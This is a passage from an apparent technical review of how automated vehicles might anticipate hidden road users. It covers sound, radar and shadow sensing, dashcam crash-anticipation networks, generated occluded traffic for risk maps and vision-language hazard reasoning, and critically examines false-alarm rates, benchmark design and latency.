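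4. The Doppler shift shows how fast the object is moving along the radar's path. To get its full speed and direction, the software assumes that it is moving parallel to the wall, as it would on a road.

A neural network then combines several radar frames to classify the object as a pedestrian or a cyclist and predict where it will go next.

Scheiner and colleagues recorded 100 sequences outdoors, with reflections from house walls, garages, a guard rail and rows of parked cars. They tested the network on 20 sequences from four scenes not used in training. It scored 75 out of 100 for finding hidden road users when a predicted box had to overlap the true one by at least a tenth, and 41 when it had to overlap by at least half. The looser standard is reasonable for a collision warning. Tracking accuracy was 0.58 for hidden road users and 0.85 for visible ones, where 1 means no misses, false alarms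 or mix-ups between road users.

Many walls may be poorer mirrors than this method assumes. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *X-band Radar Non-Line-of-Sight Imaging* that the bumps on typical walls can be as large as the wavelength of a car radar, in which case the radar waves scatter much as light does. Using a radar with a 3-centimetre wavelength, they report accurate reconstructions of hidden objects up to 40 metres away. They give ranges of 11 metres or less for several systems that sense around corners at the usual car-radar wavelength, and 2 to 6 metres for systems that use light.

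Longer waves produce a blurrier picture. The new radar can separate directions about 4 degrees apart, which is 2.8 metres at a distance of 40 metres, more than the width of a car. A neural network trained on simulated radar data sharpens the picture. The prototype needs a large antenna, which may be hard to fit on a car.

Other recent work is aimed at indoor robots. Lai, Lan and Zhao (2025), in *Non-Line-of-Sight 3D Reconstruction with Radar*, use a single radar to reconstruct the hidden part of a scene in three dimensions, rather than only locating a moving object in it. According to their project page, their data cover 32 corners between 1.3 and 4.6 metres wide, with a person out of sight behind each.

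In *Doppler-aided Position-Velocity Tracking of Hidden Objects using mmWave Radar*, Cheon, Garg and Dave (2026) tracked a small robot hidden from a fixed radar, using reflections from a sheet of drywall. The average position error was 9 centimetres, but it rose to 71 centimetres when they averaged out the Doppler information, little better than a guess in a test area about 1.5 metres square. The 9-centimetre error was measured after software had smoothed each recorded path as a whole. Before smoothing, the error was 16 centimetres, which is probably a better guide to what a robot could achieve while driving.

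### Shadows and headlights

A hidden person or car can also change the light on the ground beside a corner, though usually too faintly to notice in a single image. *Infrastructure-free NLoS Obstacle Detection for Autonomous Cars* (Naser, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2019) describes ShadowCam, a system that looks for this change across ten successive images. It shifts the images to the same viewpoint, amplifies the differences between them and adds up the pixels that changed. If the total passes a threshold, it reports that something is moving around the corner.

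An earlier version of the system needed printed markers on the floor to line up the images. Naser and colleagues replaced the markers with software that works out the camera's movement from the images themselves. At seven indoor corners, the system was right about 70% of the time with or without markers, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers then put ShadowCam on a self-driving car in a dark garage, where another car approached behind parked vehicles with its headlights on. ShadowCam detected the approaching car 0.72 seconds before the lidar did. Unlike the acoustic system, it was connected to the controls and could lower the self-driving car's target speed.

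But the garage suited the method well. The researchers had marked by hand the patch of floor to watch and tuned the threshold to the garage's lighting. They also switched off the self-driving car's headlights, which would have changed the light on the floor as the car moved, but a car on a public road at night can't turn its headlights off.

Lidar doesn't depend on existing light. *Imaging Hidden Objects with Consumer LiDAR via Motion Induced Sampling* (2026), a paper by researchers at MIT, extends imaging around corners to affordable lidars, according to Lidar News' *Consumer Lidar Can See Around Corners* (2026). Cheon and colleagues acknowledge such advances but think the small amount of light that returns after several bounces still limits optical methods in general.

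### Comparing the warnings

| Method | Warning | Test conditions | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (Xu and Sankar) | 1.69 s on average before the vehicle came into view | Car stationary, about 7–10 m from the junction | Familiar echoes and little other noise |
| Radar (Scheiner and colleagues) | No figure in seconds | Outdoors, searching an area of 60 by 80 m | A smooth surface in the right place to act as a mirror |
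| Shadows (Naser and colleagues) | 0.72 s before the lidar, in one run | Dark garage, at roughly 3–5 mph | Suitable light and a clear view of the floor by the corner |

With the same braking as in the parked-van example, a car takes about 1.5 seconds to stop from 30 km/h and 2.2 seconds from 50 km/h. If the sound-based system worked as well in a moving car, its average warning would let a car at 30 km/h stop before the other vehicle appeared. ShadowCam's 0.72 seconds is slightly less than a car needs to stop from 5 mph.

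The methods also suit different hazards. Of the three, only radar has been shown to find hidden pedestrians outdoors. A microphone array would probably not have helped much in Santa Monica, where the hidden road user was a child on foot.

### Quiet road users and noisy streets

Much of a car's noise comes from its tyres, so microphones can pick up electric cars too. Schulz and colleagues cite measurements showing that electric and petrol cars are about equally loud at 20 to 30 km/h, but electric cars are 4 to 5 decibels quieter at lower speeds. If sound spreads freely, an electric car would then have to be about 40% closer to be as loud as a petrol car. This difference matters most in car parks and slow traffic.

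Bicycles, e-scooters and pedestrians are harder to hear than cars, so silence is good evidence that only some hazards are absent. If microphones detected nine in ten hidden cars but only one in 20 hidden pedestrians (invented figures), silence would cut the odds of a hidden car about tenfold but barely change the odds of a hidden pedestrian. As with other drivers' behaviour, it is safer to let sound raise the estimated probability of a hazard than to let silence lower it.

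Busy streets cause the opposite problem. Schulz and colleagues recorded with some background noise from construction and distant traffic, but no other motor vehicles on the roads at the junction. In a city, a car on the next street also makes a sound with no visible source. By Xu and Sankar's reasoning, that sound would correctly indicate a hidden vehicle, even though that vehicle may never come near the junction.

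Echoes also differ from street to street. When Schulz and colleagues trained their classifier at the more open junctions and tested it at the more enclosed ones, accuracy fell to 66%, and it almost never recognized a hidden vehicle. Xu and Sankar retrained the classifier five times, leaving out a different junction each time. Detection at the omitted junctions averaged 76%, with 282 false alarms per hour. The system detected every approach at two of these junctions but only one of six at another. Detection was higher, at 86%, when the classifier had been trained at every junction and only the alarm threshold came from elsewhere. A company could therefore probably reuse its threshold in a new city, but would need recordings from the local streets or a way to adapt the classifier to them.

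The ego vehicle's movement is a bigger obstacle. When the Prius drove up to the junction at about 15 km/h, the original classifier detected 97% of approaches but raised about 1,660 false alarms per hour, or about one every two seconds. Xu and Sankar's rule with the 2% limit detected only 29% of approaches. They consider noise from the moving car the main barrier to using the system and plan to work on cancelling it.

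*AcousticBEV* (Liu, Wang and Adeola, 2026) gives its network the car's speed along with the sound. The system estimates the direction and distance of nearby moving vehicles, which is easier than detecting a vehicle behind a building.

Acoustic detection currently works best when the ego vehicle is stationary and has no need to brake. A stationary car could use it to decide when to pull out, but it would have to treat silence as evidence that no traffic is approaching.

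## Learning from crash videos and generated encounters

In the methods described so far, engineers decide in advance what counts as a sign of danger, such as a blind spot, a braking driver or the sound of an engine. A neural network could learn the signs itself if it had enough examples of dangerous situations. Ordinary driving recordings contain very few, so researchers either collect videos of real crashes or generate artificial encounters with hidden road users.

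### A risk score for every frame

Many drivers record the road with a dashcam, a small camera behind the windscreen, and some post videos of their crashes online. For *Anticipating Accidents in Dashcam Videos* (2016), Chan, Chen and colleagues collected 678 of these videos from six cities in Taiwan. The 2023 survey *Vision-Based Traffic Accident Detection and Anticipation* describes their work as the first to anticipate accidents in dashcam video with deep learning.

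The team cut the videos into five-second clips, 620 that ended in a crash and 1,130 without one. Their system goes through a clip frame by frame:

1. An object detector picks out up to about 20 road users.
2. The network gives each of them a weight, based on how relevant it seems after the preceding frames. A motorbike cutting across the road might get most of the weight.
3. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one frame to the next, combines the weighted objects with the whole image and outputs the probability of a crash.
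4. If the probability reaches a set threshold, the system raises an alarm.

Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty, called the loss. If the crash happens at frame y, the penalty at an earlier frame t is

−e^(−(y−t)) × log p

where p is the crash probability that the network gives at frame t. A low probability just before the crash therefore costs far more than a low probability several seconds earlier, when there may have been nothing to see. In clips without a crash, the network incurs a penalty for any frame with a high probability.

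Chan and colleagues measured accuracy by average precision, which summarizes the trade-off between recall and precision across all alarm thresholds. Recall is the share of crashes that set off an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms followed by a crash. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. The researchers also measured warning time, the average gap between the first alarm and the crash.

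The best version of the system had an average precision of 74%, compared with about 35% for guessing. With the threshold set to detect 80% of crashes, it gave 1.86 seconds of warning, and 56% of its alarms were correct. By those figures, about 103 of the 301 crash-free test clips also set off an alarm. Those 301 clips add up to 25 minutes of driving, so there were about four false alarms a minute.

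A long average warning time can result from false alarms. In *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction*, Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier studies counted any alarm before a crash as correct, even one unrelated to it, so some reported average warning times of over three seconds. Zhao and colleagues count an alarm only if it comes after something visibly abnormal has appeared, and they consider more than one false alarm a minute unacceptable.

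### Recent systems

Much of the later work has changed what the network learns to predict. Zhao and colleagues train theirs to estimate when the crash will happen, with a separate score for each moment up to two seconds ahead. *Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation* (Hicsonmez, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) uses a target that rises from 0 two seconds before the crash to 1 at impact. The target rises fastest at the beginning, reaching 0.82 one second before impact.

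Both teams tested their systems on CAP, a collection of 11,727 accident videos, and limited false alarms to 10% of crash-free clips. On average, the system by Zhao and colleagues gave a warning 0.86 seconds before the accident, and the one by Hicsonmez and colleagues gave a warning 1.13 seconds before. *RiskProp* (2026) reports 1.21 seconds on CAP under a 10% limit, though its test procedure may differ in other ways.

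The highest scores are on data from Nexar, a dashcam company. Moura, Zhu and Zvitia (2025) released 1,500 of the company's dashcam videos in *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge*, half of them showing a collision or near-collision. The test clips stop 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds before the event, and the final score is the mean of the average precisions for those three stopping times. *RiskProp* reports an average precision of 0.870 on Nexar's data.

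*Beyond the Beep* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2026) describes Nexar's own system, BADAS-2.0, which scored 0.940 on the challenge. The team started with V-JEPA2, a Meta video model that learned by predicting masked parts of videos, and trained it further on 178,500 labelled dashcam videos, over four times as many as they used for the system's predecessor. On a separate set of 888 clips of less common situations, including animals, cyclists, fog and snow, BADAS-2.0 raised an alarm before 91.3% of events, 1.31 seconds ahead on average. A car that begins braking half a second after such an alarm can slow from 50 to about 27 km/h in the time left.

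To find more training examples, Goldshmidt and colleagues ran the previous version of BADAS over millions of unlabelled drives and sent the highest-scoring clips to human reviewers. This is an efficient way to find rare events, but it tends to miss kinds of danger that the old model did not recognize. The team partly compensated by searching separately for situations such as animal crossings and night-time junctions.

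These results are hard to check independently because most of the training data is private and the company built the tests. A model can also perform much worse on footage from a different source. When Hicsonmez and colleagues trained their network on CAP and tested it on Nexar's videos, its average detection rate one second before the event was 34%, compared with 57% for a version trained on Nexar's own videos. That is a drop of two-fifths, though they describe the overall drop as slight.

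### How an accurate detector can give mostly false alarms

As an invented example, suppose a detector catches 90% of dangerous events and raises a false alarm on 5% of ordinary ten-second clips. Suppose also that a dangerous event happens once in 100 hours of driving, or 36,000 clips.

| | Balanced test set | 100 hours on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Clips with a dangerous event | 1,000 | 1 |
| Clips without one | 1,000 | about 36,000 |
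| Correct alarms | 900 | 0.9 |
| False alarms | 50 | 1,800 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 95% | 0.05% |

Both columns describe the same detector. On the road, it raises 18 false alarms an hour, and only one alarm in 2,000 is correct. For half of its alarms to be correct, it could raise a false alarm on only one in every 40,000 ordinary clips.

An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.05, or 18, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds of danger by 18. That is useful where the odds are already high, such as outside a school at drop-off time. On an ordinary road, where the odds start at 1 to 36,000, one alarm raises them only to 1 to 2,000, which hardly justifies braking.

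Accidents are many thousands of times more common in the usual test sets than on real roads. *Predict and Resist* (2025) lists three of these sets, in which 35%, 33% and 91% of the clips contain an accident. *NSF-HRPT* (2026) describes average precision as measured under "natural class imbalance", even though it uses two of these sets.

Hicsonmez and colleagues show how much performance depends on the false-alarm limit. The table gives the share of crashes their network detected on CAP, averaged over all false-alarm rates up to the limit.

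| Limit on false alarms | 0.5 s before the crash | 1 s before | 1.5 s before | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 85.2% | 70.1% | 50% |
| 10% of clips | 77.5% | 46.5% | 20.1% | 5% |
| 1% of clips | 50.0% | 10.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

In this kind of test, each crash-free clip lasts half a second, so a 10% false-alarm rate could mean up to 12 false alarms a minute. A 1% rate could mean about one a minute, roughly the most that Zhao and colleagues consider acceptable, but at that rate the network detects almost nothing 1.5 seconds ahead.

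Wang, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Observe Before You Alert*, scored several systems once a second on 1,219 dashcam videos. Their own system did best. It warned of 88% of the events, but only 19% of the seconds it flagged fell within the five seconds before an event. An openly available version of BADAS did about equally well on both measures. The scoring is harsh on some early alarms, since one given six seconds before a crash counts as false. But about two-thirds of the videos contained an event, so the share of correct alarms would be much lower in ordinary driving.

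BADAS-2.0 has a false-alarm rate of 4.6% on the Nexar challenge, down from 10.9% for its predecessor. The reduction probably came partly from training on clips that the earlier model got wrong. The rate may well be lower in daily use, because Nexar's cameras save a video when the car brakes or accelerates sharply, so even the crash-free clips are more eventful than most driving. However, a per-clip rate on these selected videos can't show how many false alarms a driver would get in an hour.

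### Hidden hazards or visible conflicts?

A network trained on crash videos could learn to recognize precursors such as brake lights ahead. But the way researchers choose and score the videos mostly rewards detecting a visible conflict early.

Moura and colleagues kept only events that were visible in the video and involved a car or truck at the front of the ego vehicle, which excludes hidden pedestrians. Ten people marked the earliest moment an attentive driver could see the danger coming, on average 1.6 seconds before the event. The clips that stop 1 or 1.5 seconds before the event include only events that people could foresee by then.

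Anticipating a hidden hazard can even lower a network's score under the rules used by Zhao and colleagues. Suppose a network raises an alarm as the ego vehicle approaches a parked van, and a child runs out two seconds later. If nothing abnormal was visible when the alarm sounded, the alarm counts as false. This rule stops networks from getting credit for lucky guesses, but it treats sensible caution near a blind spot the same way.

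Another problem with older datasets, which *BADAS* (2025) identifies, is that many of their crashes don't involve the car with the camera. In the data from Chan and colleagues, Goldshmidt and colleagues found only 13 test crashes that did. A network can do well on the rest by noticing that two other cars are about to collide.

BADAS-2.0 performed worst on animals, which are probably the closest thing to hidden hazards in its tests because they often run into the road with almost no warning. It warned of 79% of animal events, an average of 0.84 seconds ahead, compared with 94% of pedestrian events, an average of 1.32 seconds ahead.

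These networks therefore seem mainly to detect visible conflicts early, which could help a distracted human driver a good deal but adds less to an automated driving system that already tracks every visible road user. A fairer test of anticipation would use paired scenes like those made by Luo and colleagues, with the same parked vehicle and either a pedestrian behind it or nobody. The network's score should be the same for both scenes until the pedestrian appears, unless something else gives the pedestrian away. To test whether the network prepares for hidden people, researchers would compare its score near the parked vehicle with its score on an open road.

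### Generating the hidden vehicle

Whoever creates an artificial scene knows exactly what is hidden in it, which is seldom true of a dashcam video. Jia and colleagues use this to train a planner that slows down for blind spots. They begin with recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains road users' positions and a map, and add vehicles that the ego vehicle can't see:

1. The software works out which stretches of lane are hidden from the ego vehicle. It places possible vehicles there and draws their positions and speeds at random, with every value in a chosen range equally likely.
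2. A diffusion model generates a path for each vehicle. Such a model learns to turn random noise into realistic data. Here it starts with random acceleration and turning, then removes the noise step by step until the movement resembles real driving.
3. At each step, the software adjusts the hidden vehicle's movements to bring it closer to a conflict with the ego vehicle, while discouraging it from leaving the road.

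Without the third step, the hidden vehicles would mostly drive safely, as the vehicles in the recordings do. The adjustment makes dangerous encounters common, and the diffusion model keeps the driving fairly realistic.

Jia and colleagues compared the diffusion model's scenes with those from a simpler generator, which placed vehicles in the same positions and kept them at a constant speed. The average time to collision was 24.5 seconds with the diffusion model and 41.7 seconds with the simpler generator, so the diffusion model produced closer encounters. Its on-road rate was also higher, at 92.4% compared with 81.4%. Some of the generated driving is still impossible or very odd, and it remains in the scenes used to calculate risk.

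### From generated paths to a lower speed

The next step turns the paths into a risk map, a grid of half-metre cells. Each cell gets a score made up of two parts:

- Traffic-flow risk is high where many of the predicted paths pass.
- Collision risk is high where a predicted path comes close to the ego vehicle's planned path at the same moment.

total risk = α × traffic-flow risk + β × collision risk

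The designers choose the weights α and β. Suppose the ego vehicle is turning left and a truck hides the oncoming lane. Traffic-flow risk is high along the whole lane, but collision risk is high only where the turn crosses it.

A car on the road can't calculate this map directly, because it has no data on the hidden vehicles. Jia and colleagues therefore train a network that uses a map of the road and the outline of the area visible to the sensors to predict the risk at points along the lane. The network runs in about 7 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card.

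These inputs don't include other drivers' behavior. If the car ahead brakes for no visible reason, the predicted risk changes only if the braking alters what the ego vehicle can see. The network learns which places are generally dangerous, and the planner would need another source of evidence about current conditions.

The planner then chooses speeds that minimize a total cost. The cost includes penalties for abrupt changes of speed, for falling short of the target position and for getting close to visible obstacles. To these, Jia and colleagues add

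risk × speed²

at every point along the path. Halving the speed cuts this penalty to a quarter, as it does the braking distance.

A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose the planner would like to drive at speed v₀ and balances only two costs, the squared difference from v₀ and k × risk × speed², where k is a weight. The best speed is then

v = v₀ / (1 + k × risk)

With v₀ at 50 km/h and k at 1, the car drives at 40 km/h where the risk is 0.25 and at 25 km/h where it is 1. The risk penalty alone never stops the car, which avoids deadlocks but gives up the safety guarantee, as with weighted phantoms.

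### The results on Waymo recordings

The main test used 100 recorded scenes in which a real but hidden road user came into conflict with the ego vehicle. The planners controlled only the ego vehicle's speed.

| Planner | Minimum time to collision | Average time to collision | Frames with under 3 s to a collision | Risk score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores hidden road users | 3.59 s | 7.59 s | 16.3 | 1.38 |
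| Uses predictions from *Scene Informer* | 4.32 s | 13.16 s | 14.4 | 1.24 |
| Sets speed limits from reachable sets | 4.37 s | 9.09 s | 10.6 | 0.30 |
| Risk map trained on recordings only | 4.91 s | 11.57 s | 10.0 | 0.71 |
| Risk map trained with generated vehicles | 7.72 s | 35.14 s | 5.4 | 0.68 |

Jia and colleagues emphasize that their planner's minimum time to collision was 79% higher than that of the planner using *Scene Informer*, the network that predicts hidden road users from visible ones. The planner based on reachable sets was about as good as the *Scene Informer* planner by that measure, and it had by far the best risk score, which adds up the risk and speed along the path.

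Jia and colleagues suggest that the reachable-set planner got its low risk score by driving slowly. That is plausible, but slow driving can also increase time to collision, so some of the new planner's advantage may come from driving more slowly. The paper doesn't report the speeds or journey times needed to check this. Average time to collision is also a poor measure of safety, because a few pairs of vehicles that would take minutes to collide can raise it greatly.

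The comparison between the last two rows is more convincing, since both planners use the same kind of network and the same cost function. Adding generated vehicles nearly halved the time spent within three seconds of a collision. The test used real hidden road users, so the network had learned something from generated encounters that carried over to recorded ones. But the test was open-loop, so the other road users couldn't react to the ego vehicle.

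### What a risk of 0.8 means

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the event happens. With a calibrated score of 0.8, a hidden vehicle would come into conflict with the ego vehicle in eight out of ten similar situations. The risk map doesn't work like this, because its scores depend on several choices that its designers made:

- How many vehicles to add. The generated scenes contain about 37 interacting road users on average, compared with 25 in the recordings, although many blind stretches of road are empty in reality.
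- Where to put them and how fast they go. Giving every speed in a range the same chance makes an unusually fast car as likely as an ordinary one.
- How strongly to steer them towards a conflict. Hardly any real drivers try to get close to the ego vehicle.
- What kind of road user to generate. All the added road users are vehicles in hidden lanes, so the method wouldn't have produced a child on foot, like the girl in Santa Monica.

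Jia and colleagues also rescale the scores to between 0 and 1, partly to even out differences in traffic density between scenes. If they rescale each scene separately, the most dangerous spot on a quiet lane gets the same score as the most dangerous spot at a busy junction. That would discard much of the information about prior odds that comes from place and time.

The planner can work well without calibrated scores, because k can compensate for their scale. If all the scores doubled and k were halved, the car would drive as before. But someone has to choose k by judging how the car drives, and a value that works in one city may make the car too cautious or too bold in another. Uncalibrated scores also can't be used directly in an expected-cost calculation like the one for the parked van, because that calculation needs a probability.

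To calibrate the map, engineers could group real blind spots by their score and count how often somebody entered the vehicle's path. If these events are as rare as the vehicle conflicts Ma and colleagues found, collecting 100 of them would require over a million recordings. A company with a large fleet could collect that many. Nexar has already searched millions of drives for dangerous events, although a dashcam records less about the surrounding traffic than a self-driving car does.

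### Generating what the camera sees

The generator by Jia and colleagues produces only paths on a map, so its output can't be used directly to train a network that drives from camera images. Some recent simulators use world models, neural networks that learn how a scene changes over time and can generate new versions of it. *World Model-Based End-to-End Scene Generation for Accident Anticipation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies world models to accident anticipation, where they could generate types of crash that dashcam collections lack.

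With generated images, researchers can also change one thing in a scene at a time. They can make paired scenes of the same street, like those by Luo and colleagues, which are almost impossible to arrange with real recordings alone.

Making generated images more realistic doesn't settle how often hazards should appear in the training data. A simulator can produce a thousand convincing videos of children running out from behind vans, but developers still have to decide how many videos to include in which nobody runs out. *World Model-Based End-to-End Scene Generation* cautions that a long warning time can be misleading if a model flags danger indiscriminately. Developers therefore need to test a network trained on generated crashes against many hours of ordinary driving and count its false alarms.

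## Vision-language models that name the hidden hazard

A crash-risk network can give a planner a score of 0.8 but not the reason for it, so the planner can't distinguish a child on the left from a stopped car in its lane. A vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text and outputs text, could describe the danger. Such models learn from a vast range of pictures and writing before they are trained on any driving video, so they may already connect a ball rolling into the road with a child running after it.

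Researchers once had to write this kind of knowledge down by hand. Liu and colleagues describe early systems that stored possibilities such as a child coming out from behind a stopped bus and needed new entries for each new kind of hazard. A trained model could cover more situations, but it can also invent a hazard and describe it as fluently as a real one.

### Clips that stop before the hazard appears

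To train and test such models, Liu and colleagues built PotentialRiskQA, a dataset of 523 clips filmed from the driver's viewpoint. The clips come from YouTube, the Chinese video site Bilibili, existing driving datasets and the team's own controlled recordings. Each clip has three time markers:

- the moment when a precursor appears
- the moment when the hazard itself becomes visible
- the collision, or the point at which one would have happened without evasive action.

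The hazard becomes visible a median of 1.63 seconds after its precursor, and the collision typically follows about 1.5 seconds later. The models receive only frames from before the hazard becomes visible, so they can't score well just by recognizing it. That makes this a much better test of anticipation than the dashcam tests.

The largest group has 153 clips in which a road user is in a blind spot and the road layout or someone else's reaction suggests they may be there. Other groups include cargo about to fall from a truck, vehicles losing grip, and drivers who unexpectedly give way.

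For each clip, two experts summarized the precursor, the hazard and the connection between them. AI models then expanded the summaries into full answers. Doubao drafted the answers, Qwen-VL checked the drafts against the video, and GPT-4o merged the corrections. Experts audited 10% of the results and found that 3.8% of the audited samples needed new annotations.

### From scene to action in five steps

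Liu and colleagues call their trained models PR-Reasoner. A model receives five frames covering two seconds and gives an answer in five steps:

1. It describes the road, the weather and the other road users.
2. It identifies the precursor and explains why it is unusual here.
3. It names the possible hidden hazard and where it might be.
4. It suggests how to drive.
5. It gives a short command, such as "slow down and keep lane", for the automated driving system.

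In one hand-picked example, an SUV's brake lights come on ahead on a motorway. The original model found nothing unusual and recommended keeping the same speed. After training, the model inferred a possible hidden obstacle and recommended slowing down. But it contradicted itself, describing the SUV as holding a steady speed in one step and as braking hard in the next.

Liu and colleagues trained seven open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), first on two public sets of questions and answers about driving scenes and then on PotentialRiskQA. They trained the models on both the complete answer and each of its steps separately, and kept 15% of the clips, about 78, for testing. They used another model, Qwen-VL-max, to grade the answers against the experts' account and the reference answers. It scored most criteria from 0 to 3, and the researchers rescaled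 these scores to between 0 and 1.

### Better actions, but barely better explanations

These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, the largest Qwen model in the test. The margins show the 95% uncertainty range.

| What the score measures | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the scene | 0.349 ± 0.044 | 0.483 ± 0.050 |
| Identifying the hidden hazard | 0.359 ± 0.094 | 0.389 ± 0.098 |
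| Avoiding unsupported claims ("FalseRisk") | 0.043 ± 0.043 | 0.261 ± 0.098 |
| Recommending a good action | 0.595 ± 0.049 | 0.807 ± 0.029 |

The name FalseRisk is confusing, because a higher score means fewer unsupported claims.

The action score improved far more than the uncertainty could explain, but the score for identifying the hazard did not. The hazard score rose by 0.03, or about 7 marks out of a possible 234. All seven models improved at identifying hazards, by 0.09 on average, so the training probably helps a little. But the trained Qwen model's average mark was still just above 1 out of 3, where 1 means "weakly correct".

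Every clip in PotentialRiskQA leads to a hazard, so a model can recommend the right action without knowing what the hazard is. "Slow down and keep lane" would be a sensible answer to many of the clips. The grader penalizes unnecessary braking, but braking is usually necessary just before a collision. The paper doesn't include a useful comparison, a program that always answers "slow down and keep lane".

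Part of the improvement also comes from learning how to phrase a command. The action score combines safety, efficiency and whether an automated driving system could carry out the command, and this last component accounts for almost half of the gain. Phrasing commands well is useful in a working system but has little to do with anticipating hazards.

The grader may also be a problem, because it belongs to the Qwen family, as do three of the seven tested models. Bias towards that family doesn't seem to explain the main result, since action scores rose by 0.33 to 0.54 for the four InternVL models and by 0.21 to 0.36 for the three Qwen models. A more likely bias is towards the style of the reference answers, which the trained models had learned to imitate. Liu and colleagues report no comparison between the grader's marks and human ones, which would have helped to settle this.

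### Hazards that the scene does not support

The FalseRisk score of 0.261 is poor in absolute terms, equivalent to an average mark below 1 out of 3. It may also overstate the model's ability. Liu and colleagues give results by category for all 523 clips, including those used in training. Weighting the categories by size gives an overall FalseRisk score of about 0.15 after training, compared with 0.09 before. A model should do at least as well on clips it has trained on as on new ones, so the 0.261 on the test clips was probably partly luck.

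The starting score of 0.043 was also unusually low, possibly because of the prompt. The untrained Qwen model scored 0.184 for avoiding unsupported claims when asked only to name the risk and an action, but 0.043 when asked to identify a precursor first. Asking for something unusual may have encouraged the model to report it whether or not it was there. The untrained 4-billion-parameter InternVL model scored the same with both prompts, so the effect doesn't apply to every model.

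Training on the separate steps helped more than training on complete answers alone. It raised the Qwen model's FalseRisk score from 0.098 to 0.261 and its action score from 0.721 to 0.807. Showing the model three seconds of past video instead of two lowered the FalseRisk score to 0.103, perhaps because the extra frames contained more irrelevant detail.

Liu and colleagues then examined low-scoring answers. In 80.6% of these, the model connected the wrong road user, position or action, for example by attributing one vehicle's behaviour to another. It also often missed the precursor or matched the wrong cue to a familiar kind of hazard. It less often invented extra hazards outright. At crossings and junctions, the model misjudged how the ego vehicle was approaching, especially at higher speeds. Its score for identifying hazards there fell from 0.406 to 0.291 after training, even though most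 of those clips had presumably been in the training data.

Every clip in PotentialRiskQA contains a hazard, so the dataset can't be used to measure how often PR-Reasoner would brake for an imaginary obstacle in ordinary driving. A false claim in words may also be harder for a planner to discount than a false score, because the claim comes with a plausible reason but no probability.

### Does the training help a planner?

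Liu and colleagues also tested whether a planner could use what the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had learned. They gave a small planning network the model's internal activations and the ego vehicle's motion, then tested its plans on NAVSIM, a collection of recorded drives. The overall score rose from 67.13 to 71.09. Collision avoidance and forward progress both improved, so the planner didn't gain just by driving more slowly. Changing the prompt without further training had almost no effect.

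This shows that the training helped with planning, but not that learning to name hidden hazards caused the improvement. The planner never read the model's text, and the researchers did not choose the NAVSIM scenes for their hidden hazards. The improvement could have come from general practice with driving images.

The test was also open-loop. Luo and colleagues trained a driving model on hidden pedestrians. Its open-loop results improved, but in closed-loop tests it hit pedestrians about twice as often as before.

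### An answer that arrives too late

The 8-billion-parameter model takes 2.35 seconds to produce its full answer, but the median time between the precursor and the visible hazard is 1.63 seconds, so in a typical clip the hazard would appear before the model finished answering.

The timings below compare the model with an ordinary detector. They combine the median intervals with the half-second braking delay from the stopping-distance examples. They are based on the model starting work as soon as the precursor appears, and they include no time for the brakes to respond to its answer.

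| Event | Time before collision |
|---|---|
| Precursor appears | 2.9 s |
| Hazard becomes visible | 1.5 s |
| InternVL model with 4 billion parameters finishes its answer | 1.4 s |
| Brakes take hold after ordinary detection | 1.0 s |
| Qwen model with 8 billion parameters finishes its answer | 0.55 s |

By the time the larger model recommends slowing down, a car using an ordinary detector would already have been braking for almost half a second. The smaller model is slightly ahead of the detector, but slow brakes could use up most of that lead.

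If the model handles one set of frames at a time, a precursor will probably appear while it is still working on an earlier answer, which it has to finish first. That adds an average of 1.2 seconds for the larger model, bringing the total to about 3.5 seconds, by which time the median collision has already happened. Running several copies at staggered times would avoid the wait but require more computing power. The reported times come from Nvidia's H20, a data-centre card with 96 gigabytes of memory, and a computer in a car may well be slower.

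The written explanation causes little of the delay. When Liu and colleagues asked the larger model for only the final command, it still took 2.02 seconds, compared with 2.35 seconds for the full answer. Reducing the input from five frames to three saved more time, cutting the full answer to 1.64 seconds. The model's score for identifying the hazard rose slightly, to 0.444, but its FalseRisk score fell to 0.107, making it less reliable.

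The delay matters less for hazards that give a long warning. A badly loaded truck may be in view for a minute before anything falls off, and a school at drop-off time is dangerous for half an hour. The planner could use a slow model's output to keep a larger gap or lower its speed in these cases. When another car brakes suddenly, a simple rule that starts slowing the ego vehicle at once would be more useful than a good explanation two seconds later.

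### Which hidden road users matter to the plan?

PR-Reasoner looks for any hazard that a precursor suggests. *What's Hidden Matters* (Chahe, Naes and colleagues, 2026) narrows the problem to hidden road users who would change what the ego vehicle does. A hidden pedestrian about to step off the kerb affects the vehicle's plan, but a car parked round the corner usually doesn't.

To find the important ones, the researchers use planning KL-divergence (PKL), which measures how much missing information changes a plan. KL-divergence compares two sets of probabilities, P and Q, over the same outcomes:

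D(P, Q) = sum over all outcomes of P × log(P / Q)

The divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. For PKL, P is the set of probabilities for the ego vehicle's future positions when the planner is given every road user, and Q is the set when it is given only the visible ones. The method adds up the divergence over the moments in the plan.

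The importance of a hidden road user is then the amount by which revealing that person or vehicle brings the plan closer to the fully informed one:

gain = PKL with visible road users only − PKL with visible road users plus the hidden one

In an invented example with one future moment, a planner can either stop or drive on. A planner with information about all road users stops with a probability of 90%, and one with information about only the visible ones stops with a probability of 20%. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.2) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.8), or 1.146 with natural logarithms.

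| Road users known to the planner | Probability of stopping | Divergence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible ones only | 20% | 1.146 | – |
| Visible ones and a pedestrian behind a van | 85% | 0.011 | 1.135 |
| Visible ones and a cyclist behind a hedge | 40% | 0.551 | 0.595 |
| Visible ones and a car parked round the corner | 20% | 1.146 | 0 |

The pedestrian ranks highest and the parked car doesn't matter. The gains add up to more than the original divergence because the pedestrian and the cyclist are each a reason to stop.

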